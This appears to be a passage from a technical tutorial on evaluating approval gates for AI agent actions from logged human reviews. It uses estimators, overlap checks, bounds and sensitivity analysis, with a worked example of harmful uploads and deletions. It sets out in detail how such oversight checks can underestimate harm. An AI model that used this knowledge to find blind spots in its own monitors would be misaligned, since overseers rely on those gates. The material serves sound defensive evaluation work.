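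The log must also show when each harm occurred. If the check would stop a session at step 2, it would prevent a harmful command at step 3 but not one at step 1. A log that only marks whole sessions as harmful can't be used to tell these cases apart. With step-by-step records of harm from 300 sessions, Zhao and colleagues could certify that a stopping check would keep harm to at most 6.4% of sessions. Without those records, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%.

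A gate that replaces the reviewers, however, can approve actions they denied, even if it looks strict. For example, a gate that blocks every upload and approves everything else would let through the 100 routine commands and 500 deletions that the reviewers denied, and the log has no outcomes for any of them.

### Three estimators

Let π(X) be the probability that the new policy approves an action with features X. The aim is to estimate V(π), the average number of harmful actions per proposal, where a denial counts as no harm. If the new policy approves everything, π(X) is always 1, and the true V(π) in the running example is 4.14%.

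The *direct method* adds up a model's predicted probabilities of harm, p(X), for the actions the new policy would approve:

V̂(direct) = (1/n) Σ π(Xᵢ) · p(Xᵢ)

Here n is the number of proposals. A model trained on the approved rows predicts a 1% chance of harm for routine commands and 5% for uploads. The approved rows contain no deletions, so suppose the model also predicts 5% for those. The direct method's estimate is then 80 + 75 + 25 = 180 harmful actions, or 1.80%.

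*Inverse-propensity weighting* needs no model of harm. It applies the reweighting described earlier to the recorded harms:

V̂(weighted) = (1/n) Σ Aᵢ · [π(Xᵢ) / e(Xᵢ)] · Yᵢ

The reviewers approved a share e(X) of the proposals with features X, and dividing by e(X) cancels that share. On average, this leaves π(X) · P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1). If denial is ignorable and e(X) is above zero, this equals π(X) · P(Y = 1 | X), which is the right answer. In the example, the calculation gives 79 / 0.9875 + 45 / 0.6 = 155 harmful actions, or 1.55%. (Dividing by the sum of the weights, 9,500, instead of the 10,000 proposals gives the 1.63% found earlier by reweighting.)

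The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the direct estimate and uses the approved rows to correct it:

V̂(doubly robust) = (1/n) Σ { π(Xᵢ) · p(Xᵢ) + Aᵢ · [π(Xᵢ) / e(Xᵢ)] · (Yᵢ − p(Xᵢ)) }

| Kind of action | Direct | Weighted | Doubly robust | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine commands | 80 | 80 | 80 | 89 |
| Network uploads | 75 | 75 | 75 | 225 |
| Deletions in shared storage | 25 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
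| All | 180 (1.80%) | 155 (1.55%) | 180 (1.80%) | 414 (4.14%) |

The direct and doubly robust estimates are the same here because the model already fits the approved rows, leaving nothing to correct. If the model had predicted 2% for uploads, the direct estimate would have fallen to 1.35%. The approved uploads would then have included 45 harmful ones where the model predicted 18, so the doubly robust estimator would have added 27 / 0.6 = 45 harmful actions and returned to 1.80%. The doubly robust estimate can also be correct when the propensity is wrong. If the analyst had put the approval rate for uploads at 80%, the weighted estimate would have fallen to 1.36%, but the doubly robust estimate, with the original model, would have stayed at 1.80%.

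### Why double robustness fails without overlap

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) derives the bias, or average error, that remains when the harm model and the estimated propensities are both imperfect. Let Δ be the predicted harm rate minus the true one, and let ϱ be the true propensity divided by the estimated one. The bias is the average of (1 − ϱ) · Δ over the actions the new policy would approve, so it is zero if either the model is right (Δ = 0) or the propensities are right (ϱ = 1).

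For deletions, the true propensity is zero, so ϱ is zero whatever positive number the analyst puts in the denominator, and all of Δ remains. The model predicts 5% when the true rate is 20%, an error of 15 percentage points on 5% of proposals. This accounts for 75 of the missed harmful actions. The correction cannot reduce this error because it uses only approved rows, and no deletions were approved.

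The estimate for uploads misses 150 harmful uploads, even though the same formula gives a bias of zero because the propensity of 60% is exactly right. The formula assumes that an action's outcome depends only on its recorded features and the decision, and therefore that denial is ignorable. Better propensities would not reduce the error in the estimate.

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets. For each example, they picked a label at random and revealed only whether it was right. Over 500 repetitions, the weighted and doubly robust estimates were unbiased, the doubly robust ones varied less, and the direct method had a much larger bias. But every label had the same known chance of selection, so the design guaranteed overlap and ignorability. Neither is guaranteed when human reviewers make the decisions, and on Monedo's loans the doubly robust estimate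 did worst.

### Three remedies for actions never approved

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) point out in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that inverse-propensity weighting in effect assigns a value of zero to every action the old policy never took. The consequences depend on the reward scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1, zero is the worst possible result, and a policy trained on the weighted estimate will avoid unfamiliar actions. When the researchers shifted the rewards to run from −1 to 0, zero became the best possible result, and the trained policies got much worse. An approval log has the same problem because it records no harm as 0, so the weighted estimate treats actions the old policy never took as harmless.

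There are three remedies for actions that the old policy never took. The first restricts the actions by forbidding the new policy from taking any of these. The second extrapolates the reward by filling in a value for the missing outcomes, either the worst possible value or a model's prediction. The third restricts the policy by letting it take these actions at most a small share, κ, of the time.

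An analyst can check that limit without knowing which actions lack support. Each row's weight is the new policy's probability of making the logged decision, divided by the old policy's probability of making it. The average weight and the unsupported share add up to 1, apart from sampling error. For "approve everything", denied rows have a weight of zero and the approved rows' weights add up to 9,500. The average over 10,000 proposals is 0.95, so the unsupported share is 5%, which corresponds to the 500 deletions.

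The table applies each remedy to "approve everything", with κ set at 1%.

| Remedy | Deletions approved | Estimated harmful actions | Actually harmful | Harmless deletions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the actions | 0 | 155 | 314 | 400 |
| Extrapolate the worst outcome | 500 | 655 | 414 | 0 |
| Extrapolate the model's 5% | 500 | 180 | 414 | 0 |
| Restrict the policy to κ = 1% | 100, at random | 155 to 255 | 334 | 320 |

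Restricting the policy limits the possible error from deletions to 100 harmful actions, because the gate approves only 100 deletions. All the remedies leave the estimate for uploads 150 too low, because they deal only with missing overlap. Extrapolating the worst outcome overestimates the total only because it overestimates the harm from deletions by 400.

Sachdeva and colleagues trained new policies on two logs after removing every choice the old policy made less than 1% of the time. One log came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, where the policy chose a category and the only feedback was whether the choice was right. The other log came from credit-card data, with eight possible actions.

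Restricting the actions did badly on both datasets, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Extrapolating with a model usually beat assuming the worst. Only restricting the policy and the doubly robust method did well on both datasets, but the doubly robust method did worse when some of its model's inputs were withheld. Restricting the policy uses no such model, so it was unaffected. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of restricting the policy fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of unsupported choices rose from 43% to 81%.

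Sachdeva and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the policy. This advice doesn't carry over easily to an approval gate. A wrong category for a photograph loses one point, and the best category may be one the old policy ignored. An approval gate can only approve or deny, and denial is always available and usually safe. For deletions, restricting the actions blocks 400 harmless deletions and requires only a list of the kinds of action that reviewers never approve. Restricting the policy to κ = 1% would allow 100 deletions with unknown outcomes, which is worthwhile mainly if the company records what happens and learns from it.

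### Assuming that similar actions have similar risks

There is an option between relying on a model's single guess and assuming the worst case. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value of a policy into a part with overlap, which they estimate by weighting, and a part without, which they bound. They assume that the harm rate changes gradually with the features, so two actions whose features are a distance d apart have harm rates that differ by at most L · d, where L is a constant. The largest possible harm rate for a never-approved action is then the smallest value of p(Xⱼ) + L · d over all approved actions j. The smallest possible rate is the largest value of p(Xⱼ) − L · d. Neither can go below 0% or above 100%.

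Suppose the company scores each folder from 0 to 1 by how widely colleagues use it. Among the routine commands, the reviewers approved deletions in folders with scores up to 0.2, where the harm rate was 2%. The 500 deletions in shared storage all have a score of 0.5, which is 0.3 above the highest score among those approved deletions.

| Limit on change, L | Possible harm rate for shared deletions | Possible harm rate for "approve everything" |
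|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% to 17% | 1.55% to 2.40% |
| 1 | 0% to 32% | 1.55% to 3.15% |
| None | 0% to 100% | 1.55% to 6.55% |

The true rate for deletions is 20%, so L = 0.5 is too strict and the range it gives is wrong. The log could show that L is too small, if harm rates among approved actions changed faster than L allows, but it could never show that L is large enough, because the rate may rise more steeply where nobody has approved anything. Khan and colleagues suggest working backwards from the decision. If the company would accept a total estimate of up to 3%, it can tolerate 145 harmful deletions, a rate of 29%, which corresponds to L = 0.9. The people who run the shared storage can then discuss whether risk could rise faster than that. Their discussion would cover only the deletions, and the total also includes the error for uploads.

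Khan and colleagues tested the method on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen articles at random. They simulated a site that never showed weaker articles to visitors who were unlikely to click, and used its log to evaluate policies that sometimes showed them. At most 16.8% of visits lacked overlap. A model alone overestimated the clicks. With L = 1, the method's ranges were 74% to 92% narrower than without a smoothness assumption. At larger values of L, the ranges consistently overlapped with the result from the random data.

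Yahoo described each visitor with five numbers between 0 and 1, so the distance between two visitors has a clear meaning. An approval log mostly contains categories, such as the tool and the command, and Khan and colleagues warn that the mean outcome may differ sharply between categories. There is also no obvious way to measure how far an upload is from a deletion. The method is therefore most useful within one kind of action that varies by degree, such as the size of a deletion or the number of people who use the folder.

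### Sessions with many steps

So far each action has counted separately. To estimate how often a whole session ends in harm, an analyst has to weight whole sessions, and the weights multiply. If aₜ is the decision at step t and hₜ is everything that happened before it, a session of T steps has the weight

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / e(aₜ | hₜ)

An evaluation of "approve everything" can use only sessions without a denial. If a session has 50 routine commands and five uploads, the chance that reviewers approve all 55 actions is 0.9875⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵, or 4.1%. Out of 1,000 such sessions, about 41 have to represent all the others, each with a weight of 24. With ten uploads per session, about three sessions remain, each with a weight of 310.

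The bias also grows. If each upload has a 5% risk, 23% of sessions with five uploads include at least one harm, compared with 56% at the true risk of 15%. In the few uninterrupted sessions, reviewers found nothing suspicious five times in a row, so these sessions are the least representative in the log.

*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) shows that a better statistical method cannot always solve this problem. In one version of its proof, two environments produce identical logs except in rare informative sessions. If each session has a chance p of being informative, even the best method picks the wrong environment with probability ½(1 − p)ⁿ after n sessions. When p is 0.32%, the chance that a session with ten uploads runs uninterrupted, the probability of error is still 26% after 200 sessions.

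A denial also changes what the agent does next. If a gate refuses an action and lets the agent try again, the log has no record of what the agent would do after the refusal. Zhao and colleagues examined two such gates, using a log of 7,200 sessions in which every command had run. Gate 1 would have intervened in 14% of the sessions and gate 2 in 41%.

| Source of the estimate | Harmful sessions, gate 1 | Harmful sessions, gate 2 |
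|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Treating each refusal as the end of the session | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Removing refused commands and keeping the rest | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Rerunning the agent from the point of refusal | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers had decided to approve a gate only if they were confident that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%. They could not decide on either gate from the log alone. Treating refusals as the end of the session would have led them to approve gate 1, which failed the live test. Rerunning only the interrupted sessions, from saved copies of the sandbox, led to the right decision on both gates and took 15% as many agent calls as testing both live.

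These gates were stricter than the policy that produced the log, which is why Zhao and colleagues advise companies to log under the most permissive policy that is safe. A company with a human approval log has the opposite problem when it wants to loosen review. After each denial, the session would have continued differently if the reviewer had approved the action, and nobody saved the state of the machine at that point.

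One compromise is to evaluate each step separately rather than whole sessions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for a chatbot that chose a tool and a style at each turn. It estimates the propensities from the log and caps all weights at 50. For an approval gate, this method estimates how often the next approval would be harmful in situations that arose under the old policy. It doesn't cover the new situations that a looser gate would lead to, such as the one after a successful deletion.

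### Evaluating a new agent

A company may also want to use its log to evaluate a new agent, not just a new gate. Evaluating an agent is harder because a gate chooses between two options, while an agent can write any text. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents on tasks such as shopping on a website and following instructions in a simulated household. The weights on the logged sessions spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so a single session could outweigh all the others.

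Their alternative is a *world model*, which learns from the log how the environment responds and then simulates the new agent step by step. They scored how well each method ranked policies, with 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed ranking. Over six comparisons, the world model averaged 0.82, inverse-propensity weighting −0.61 and the doubly robust method −0.15.

Most of the comparisons ranked five versions of the same agent, which differed only in how often they acted at random. The uncertainty was large, and in one case the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1. The ranking also gives little information about absolute harm rates, which a company with a 10% limit needs. An approval log contains no examples of a denied deletion taking effect in shared storage, so a world model trained on it would have to predict the result without data.

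Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same weakness in single answers. They used 4,961 prompts and five language-model configurations, and treated one configuration's answers as the log. The effective sample size of the weighted answers was initially below 1% of the actual number. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the weighted estimates still put only 47% of pairs of configurations in the right order, no better than chance. Smoothing did not fix the ranking because the logged configuration had rarely written the kinds of answers that the others typically gave.

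Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated automatic judge put 94% of pairs in the right order. This works because writing an answer does no damage. A company can likewise get a new gate's decision on every logged action at almost no cost, but it cannot carry out the 500 deletions to see what happens.

### Logs in which a gate made the decisions

Overlap becomes scarcer as automatic gates replace reviewers. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same action, so every kind of action has a propensity of 0 or 1. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats this as the extreme form of missing support, in which existing estimators fail because of bias rather than variance. Its solution for recommendation lists relies on the randomness of users' clicks. A single approval prompt has no such randomness, because no second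 party chooses randomly among several actions.

A language model that acts as a gate may be less consistent than a fixed rule. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test of Claude Code's checker, it gave different verdicts on the same actions. A company could run its gate several times on each logged action and use the share of approvals as the propensity. If the company also saved the gate's full input, denial would be ignorable, because only chance could make decisions on the same input differ. This method isn't available with human reviewers, and it helps only with borderline actions, because an action that the gate denies every time still has no overlap.

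### Checks to make before trusting an estimate

Together, three quantities show whether a log contains enough of what a new policy would approve: the share of the policy's approvals that lack overlap, the effective sample size and the largest weight. The table gives them for "approve everything", first with the log from the running example and then with a log in which the reviewers had approved a random five of the 500 deletions.

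| Check | No deletions approved | Five deletions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals without overlap | 5% | 0% |
| Effective sample size | 8,513 of 8,800 | 1,650 of 8,805 |
| Largest weight | 1.67 | 100 |
| Weighted estimate of harm | 1.55% | 1.55%, plus 1 point for each harmful deletion among the five |

The second log contains more information, but two of the three checks look much worse. Effective sample size is calculated only from logged rows, so it is highest when the difficult actions are missing altogether. Landesberg and Narayan found this problem and recommend first checking *coverage*, the share of logged answers that fall in the range where the new policy's most typical 90% lie. If coverage is below 70%, they recommend not relying on weighted logs. They calibrated that threshold for detecting small differences in quality with about 5,000 answers, so it is only a rough guide for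 other data.

Even the share of approvals without overlap can make the problem look small. The 500 deletions are only 5% of the new policy's approvals, but they are 42% of the 1,200 actions it would approve that the reviewers denied. A company should report the second figure too, because the new policy makes a difference only for those 1,200 actions. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) similarly finds that overlap depends on how much the old and new policies disagree. Its indicators of overlap are useful for judging a whole log, but poor at showing which of several candidate policies has the most accurate estimate. Within a single log, they pointed in the right direction only 58% of the time.

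Five approved deletions technically provide overlap, but the estimate is still very unstable. If the true harm rate is 20%, there is a 33% chance that none of the five is harmful, and the estimate stays at 1.55%. One harmful deletion raises it to 2.55%, and two raise it to 3.55%. Landesberg and Narayan give a lower limit for the standard error of any such weighted estimate, σα / √(βn), where α is the share of the new policy's decisions that fall in the poorly covered group, β is the same share in the log, and σ is the standard deviation of outcomes within the group. For these deletions, α is 5%, β is 0.05% and σ is 0.4, so the standard error is at least 0.9 percentage points, however many routine commands the log contains.

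Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a cap of 50, each harmful deletion would count as 50 instead of 100, so the estimate would miss half the harm from deletions on average. Dropping kinds of action with little overlap changes what is being estimated, as *DOLCE* (2025) points out, because the result then applies only to the remaining kinds. Dropping them is acceptable if the new gate also leaves those kinds to a person.

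These checks are necessary even when the confidence interval is narrow. In the running example, the usual 95% interval around the weighted estimate is about 1.3% to 1.8%, far below the true value of 4.14%. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) reports that the direct method can also produce narrow intervals that miss the true value when overlap is limited.

None of the checks would have raised a warning about uploads, which have small weights and 900 recorded outcomes. Yet uploads account for 150 of the 259 harmful actions that the weighted estimate misses.

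## Using disagreement between reviewers to bound what is unknown

A 5% estimate of the harm rate for uploads doesn't show how little is known about the 600 uploads that reviewers denied. An analyst can instead report the full range of harm rates compatible with the log. That range is often too wide to base a decision on, but differences between reviewers can narrow it, because a lenient reviewer approves some actions that a strict one would have denied.

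### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski worked out in 1989 and 1990 how to calculate such a range without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. The lowest possible harm rate treats every denied action as harmless, and the highest treats every denied action as harmful:

e(X) · P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | X) ≤ e(X) · P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1) + 1 − e(X)

| Kind of action | Lowest possible harm rate | Highest possible harm rate | True harm rate |
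|---|---|---|---|
| Routine commands | 0.99% | 2.24% | 1.11% |
| Network uploads | 3% | 43% | 15% |
| Deletions in shared storage | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| All | 1.24% | 13.24% | 4.14% |

Earlier, scoring every denied upload as harmless gave an estimate of 3%, and scoring every one as harmful gave 43%. Both are bad estimates, but the true rate must lie between them if the recorded outcomes are correct.

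The width of the range equals the share of actions that reviewers denied, so a longer log does not narrow it. The bounds are still enough for some decisions. If the company applies its 10% limit to routine commands, it can approve all of them, because even if all 100 denied commands were harmful, the harmful share would be 2.24%. It can't decide about uploads, because 10% lies inside their range.

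### Two reviewers with different standards

Suppose two people reviewed the uploads, and the software sent each of them 750 at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 300 |
| Denied | 150 | 450 |
| Harmful among approved | 39 (6.5%) | 6 (2%) |
| Lowest possible harm rate among all 750 | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Highest possible harm rate among all 750 | 25.2% | 60.8% |

Because assignment was random, both batches have the same harm rate, apart from chance. That rate must be in both ranges, so it is between 5.2% and 25.2%. This range is half as wide as the original, and the only new information is who made each decision. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to about 3.6% to 28.3%.

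With more than two reviewers, the analyst takes the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. If each reviewer handled only a few uploads, these two limits will partly reflect luck, and the range between them will tend to be too narrow.

The analyst can learn more by assuming that A would approve everything B would. In a batch of 750, A then approves the same 300 uploads as B and another 300 besides. A's approvals include 33 more harmful uploads than B's, so the harm rate among the extra 300 is 33 / 300, or 11%. (The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 15%.)

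This figure matters if the company is considering asking B to be as lenient as A. A's average harm rate of 6.5% is below the 10% limit, but it includes the safe uploads that both reviewers approve. The additional uploads that B would approve have a harm rate of 11%, which is above the limit.

We can raise the lower limit for all uploads by assuming that the 150 A denied are at least as risky as those extra 300. The 150 then include at least 16.5 harmful uploads on average, and the overall rate is at least 7.4%. The assumption is reasonable if reviewers deny the riskiest actions first. In the example, about 49% of A's denied uploads are harmful.

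### When random assignment or consistent ordering fails

Combining the two ranges requires random assignment, at least among uploads with the same recorded features. That condition fails if the log doesn't record the time and A works nights, when the agent mostly uploads backups. The analyst should compare the destinations, file sizes and projects in the two batches, although the batches could still differ in ways the log doesn't record.

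Reviewers must also have no effect on the outcome except by approving or denying. If A corrects file paths before approving, or watches each upload and stops it when something looks wrong, the same upload is safer with A than with B. The two batches then no longer have the same harm rate.

The 11% figure also depends on reviewers having a consistent order of strictness, which economists call *monotonicity*. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example in which it fails. Three judges each decide 1,000 cases, in which 600 defendants were negligent and 400 were diligent. Judge 1 finds more defendants liable than judge 3 (59% against 51%), but is stricter only with the negligent ones. Judge 1 is better at telling the two groups apart, and wrongly finds only 20 diligent defendants liable, while judge 3 wrongly finds 180 liable.

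Applying the same subtraction to these judges gives an impossible rate. Judge 3 clears 80 more people than judge 1 but 240 more negligent ones, so the negligence rate among the extra 80 would be 300%. Smaller violations can produce wrong rates that look plausible. If B would approve 100 harmless uploads that A would deny, A must approve 400 that B would deny. The harm rate among those 400 is 33 / 400, or about 8%, which is below the company's limit.

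The log can sometimes disprove a consistent ordering, but it can't prove one. For example, the ordering is disproved if B approves more harmful uploads than A. Blind second reviews are a more direct test.

### Comparing a gate with a stricter reviewer

*Contraction*, the method that *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced, compares a model with human decision-makers without estimating any missing outcomes. To compare a gate with reviewer B, the analyst would:

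1. Take the most lenient reviewer's approvals, which are A's 600 uploads.
2. Rank those 600 by the gate's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the approval rate matches B's. B approved 300 of 750, so this means removing 300.
4. Count the harmful uploads that remain, divide by all 750 in A's batch, and compare the result with B's 6 / 750, or 0.8%.

The gate has to remove 33 of A's 39 harmful uploads, leaving six, to match B. Suppose it removes 35, leaving four, a rate of 0.5%. Removing 300 uploads at random would have left about 20 harmful ones. The gate appears to beat B, but the difference between four and six could easily be chance. The company would need about 14,600 uploads per reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

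Contraction works even if A and B know things that the log leaves out, because it uses only recorded outcomes and the two batches are comparable. However, it evaluates A and the gate working together. If the gate worked alone and chose the 300 uploads it rated safest from all 750, it might choose some that A denied. If it chose 20 of these, about ten would be harmful at the 49% harm rate among A's denials, and the gate would do worse than B. Contraction is therefore most reliable when the gate would also deny nearly everything that the lenient reviewer denied.

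Nor can contraction evaluate a gate that approves more than A's 80%, since there are no further approved uploads to add.

### The New York bail study

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this approach to bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released nearly three quarters of them, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear.

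Some of the evidence against the judges required no assumptions about missing outcomes. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those they released failed to appear.

The study's best-known estimates come from a simulation in which the model decided whom to jail. Failures to appear fell by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the jail population fell by 41.9% with no more failures to appear. But for defendants whom judges had jailed, the simulation estimated outcomes from released defendants with similar recorded features, which assumes ignorable denial.

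The researchers used contraction to check whether the gains depended on this assumption. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing more of them, starting with those the model rated riskiest. This would have prevented more failures to appear than stricter judges did by jailing the same additional number.

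Contraction supports the claim that judges could choose better among people whom lenient judges release. It provides much less support for the 41.9% figure, because a large reduction in jailing might mean releasing people whom even lenient judges jail. A company that wants a gate to approve more actions than its reviewers do has the same problem.

Judges may also have goals that the model ignores, such as preventing violent crime or treating racial groups equally. The researchers found reductions in every category of crime they examined, and could achieve gains while reducing racial disparities. They could not check for reasons that the records omit, such as a defendant's duty to care for a child. The simulation also assumes that courts follow the model, but judges can overrule it.

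Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Ashesh Rambachan's later, more cautious estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a lower limit, so it doesn't show that the other judges predict well.

### Why an exact answer needs a strong assumption

Economists would call the assignment of reviewers an *instrumental variable*, because it changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when such a variable reveals the exact harm rate. With J standing for the reviewer, their formula is

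P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(AY, J | X) / Cov(A, J | X)

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two reviewers, the formula reduces to the difference in recorded harm divided by the difference in approval rates: (5.2% − 0.8%) / (80% − 40%) = 11%. This is the harm rate found earlier among the uploads that only A approves, but the formula treats it as the rate for all uploads, which is actually 15%.

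The formula is correct only if the gap between the reviewers' approval rates is the same for harmful and harmless uploads. In the example, A approves about 35% of harmful uploads and B about 5%, a gap of 29 percentage points. For harmless uploads, the rates are 88% and 46%, a gap of 42 points. The reviewers disagree more often about harmless uploads, so the uploads they disagree about are safer than uploads in general.

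Chen and colleagues describe three situations in which their condition holds:

- The log records everything that helps to predict harm.
- The unrecorded facts that influence reviewers are unrelated to the unrecorded facts that influence harm.
- Every reviewer responds to unrecorded facts in the same way, so that discovering a suspicious address lowers A's and B's chances of approving by the same number of percentage points.

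None of these is plausible for uploads. Reviewers are useful because they notice dangers that the log omits, and some notice more than others. Chen and colleagues also consider their condition too strong for many real cases. Without it, their analysis gives the same range as before, 5.2% to 25.2%, and they prove that narrowing it would require further information or assumptions.

They then train a model to minimise its worst possible error over the range. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means comparing how far the range extends above 50% with how far it extends below. With the company's 10% limit in place of 50%, the range for uploads extends 15.2 points above the limit and 4.8 points below. Approving could therefore be a bigger mistake than denying, so a gate that had to treat all uploads alike would deny them.

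Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten bank officers, assigned each application to one at random, and hid the outcomes of rejected applications. The officers' decisions depended partly on a variable hidden from the models. The more this variable influenced the decisions, the more the researchers' methods improved on a model trained only on accepted loans. Reweighting gave little or no improvement.

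The model trained on ranges also did better than the one trained on exact estimates, even when the condition for an exact answer held. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the exact formula divides by an estimated quantity. If two reviewers have nearly the same approval rate, a small sampling error in the difference between their rates can change the answer greatly.

### Capping how much riskier denied actions may be

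A *sensitivity analysis* lies between assuming ignorable denial and assuming nothing. The analyst caps how much riskier denied actions can be than approved ones with the same features, then varies the cap to see when the decision changes.

*Hidden Tails* sets the cap in terms of odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The odds among denied actions can be at most Γ times the odds among approved ones, and at least 1/Γ times. If p is the harm rate among approved actions, the highest rate allowed among denied ones is

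Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

For uploads, p is 5%.

| Cap, Γ | Highest harm rate among denied uploads | Possible harm rate among all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignorable denial) | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 4.0% to 6.8% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 3.5% to 10.0% |
| 8 | 29.6% | 3.3% to 14.9% |
| None | 100% | 3% to 43% |

The top of the range reaches the company's 10% limit when Γ is about 4.0, which corresponds to a harm rate of 17.5% among denied uploads. A useful report would therefore state that approving all uploads meets the limit only if the odds of harm are no more than about four times as high for denied uploads as for approved ones. People who know the uploads can debate that claim more easily than an estimate of 5% alone.

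Disagreement between reviewers gives a rough idea of how large Γ should be, although the log does not determine it. The harm rate is 2% among the uploads B approved and 11% among those that only A would approve, so the odds of harm are six times as high in the second group. It would be optimistic to assume a much smaller increase for the uploads A denied.

Planted prompts give a more direct answer, because Γ follows from the catch rate, c, and the false-denial rate, f:

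Γ = [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − f) / f]

For uploads, c is 80% and f is about 33%, so Γ is about 8.1. This is twice the value at which the decision changes, so the company should not approve all uploads. As before, the reliability of this answer depends on how closely the planted uploads match real ones.

### Certifying the size of the worst errors

A gate can have a good average score but be badly wrong about a few actions. *Hidden Tails*, published in November 2026, therefore applies the same cap to *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. In its experiments the loss is (p − Y)², the squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome Y.

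If a gate assigns every upload a 5% risk of harm, its squared-error loss is 0.9025 for a harmful upload and 0.0025 for a harmless one. The average loss among the 20% of uploads with the highest loss is 0.23 if 5% of all uploads are harmful, and 0.68 if 15% are.

For a denied upload, the analyst knows both possible losses but not their probabilities. To find the highest tail loss, the analyst gives the larger loss the highest probability the cap allows. With Γ = 4, the bounds on the tail loss for uploads are 0.16 and 0.45. The true value, 0.68, is above this range because the true Γ is about 8.1.

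A *certificate* widens the range further to allow for sampling error. If its upper end is below the company's limit and the cap is right, the gate passes. In a simulation with Γ = 2, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 reduced the certificate's average width from 0.614 to 0.147. The width due to missing outcomes stayed at 0.095.

*Hidden Tails* applies the method to Lending Club applications from 2012, of which only 53,367 (14%) had become loans with known outcomes. It compares three models by their loss on the worst 5% of cases. A logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults did best on funded loans alone, with a loss of 0.661, but came last when the loss was estimated over all applicants, at 0.813. The all-applicant estimates for the other two models were 0.805 for an ordinary logistic regression and 0.733 for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

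The ranking changed even with Γ = 1, which assumes the lender's staff had no hidden knowledge, so the change came from including applicants unlike those who had received loans. No funded loan can represent the applicants with credit scores below 660, so the new ranking depends on extrapolation and may also be wrong.

A second experiment could check the method's results because it used loans whose outcomes were known. It hid about 55% of those outcomes in 20 different ways, using a true Γ of 3. With the cap correctly set to 3, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models correctly on the worst 5% of cases and left the other 23 undecided. With the cap set to 1, it ranked every pair but got 16 of 120 wrong across two tail levels. With the cap below 2, the estimated ranges never contained the true tail loss. Even with the correct cap, they contained it in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials until the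 analysis widened them for sampling error.

A low tail loss does not make a gate useful. A model that gives every case a 50% chance of harm has a loss of exactly 0.25 whatever the outcome. Its tail loss is therefore known with certainty, and is lower than that of all three lending models, but the model can't distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one.

### Finding a policy that is better whatever the missing outcomes are

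A company may be able to show that one policy is better than another without knowing the harm rate of either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, which first appeared in June 2026, uses this idea to compare policies that affect two groups of people. It has two measures of accuracy, the share of wrong decisions in each group, and one measure of unfairness, the gap between the groups' approval rates. A policy is on the *frontier* if no other policy is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

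The test fills in each missing outcome so that the current policy's decision is correct, which makes that policy look as good as possible. If another policy still has fewer errors in both groups and is no less fair, it is better whatever the missing outcomes would have been. The researchers show how to find the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy.

The running example illustrates the comparison with a single group. Suppose the current gate denies every routine command. The most favourable assumption for this gate is that all 100 commands the reviewers denied were harmful. It is then right about 179 commands and wrong about 7,821. Even under that assumption, a gate that approves everything is wrong about only 179, so it is certainly more accurate.

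For uploads, the same test ranks approving everything above denying everything, a conclusion the company should reject. A gate that denies every upload blocks at least 855 harmless ones, while a gate that approves every upload allows at most 645 harmful ones, so approving everything produces fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes are. But up to 43% of the approved uploads could be harmful, and the test treats leaking customer data as no worse than blocking a harmless upload, while the company considers harm ten times as bad.

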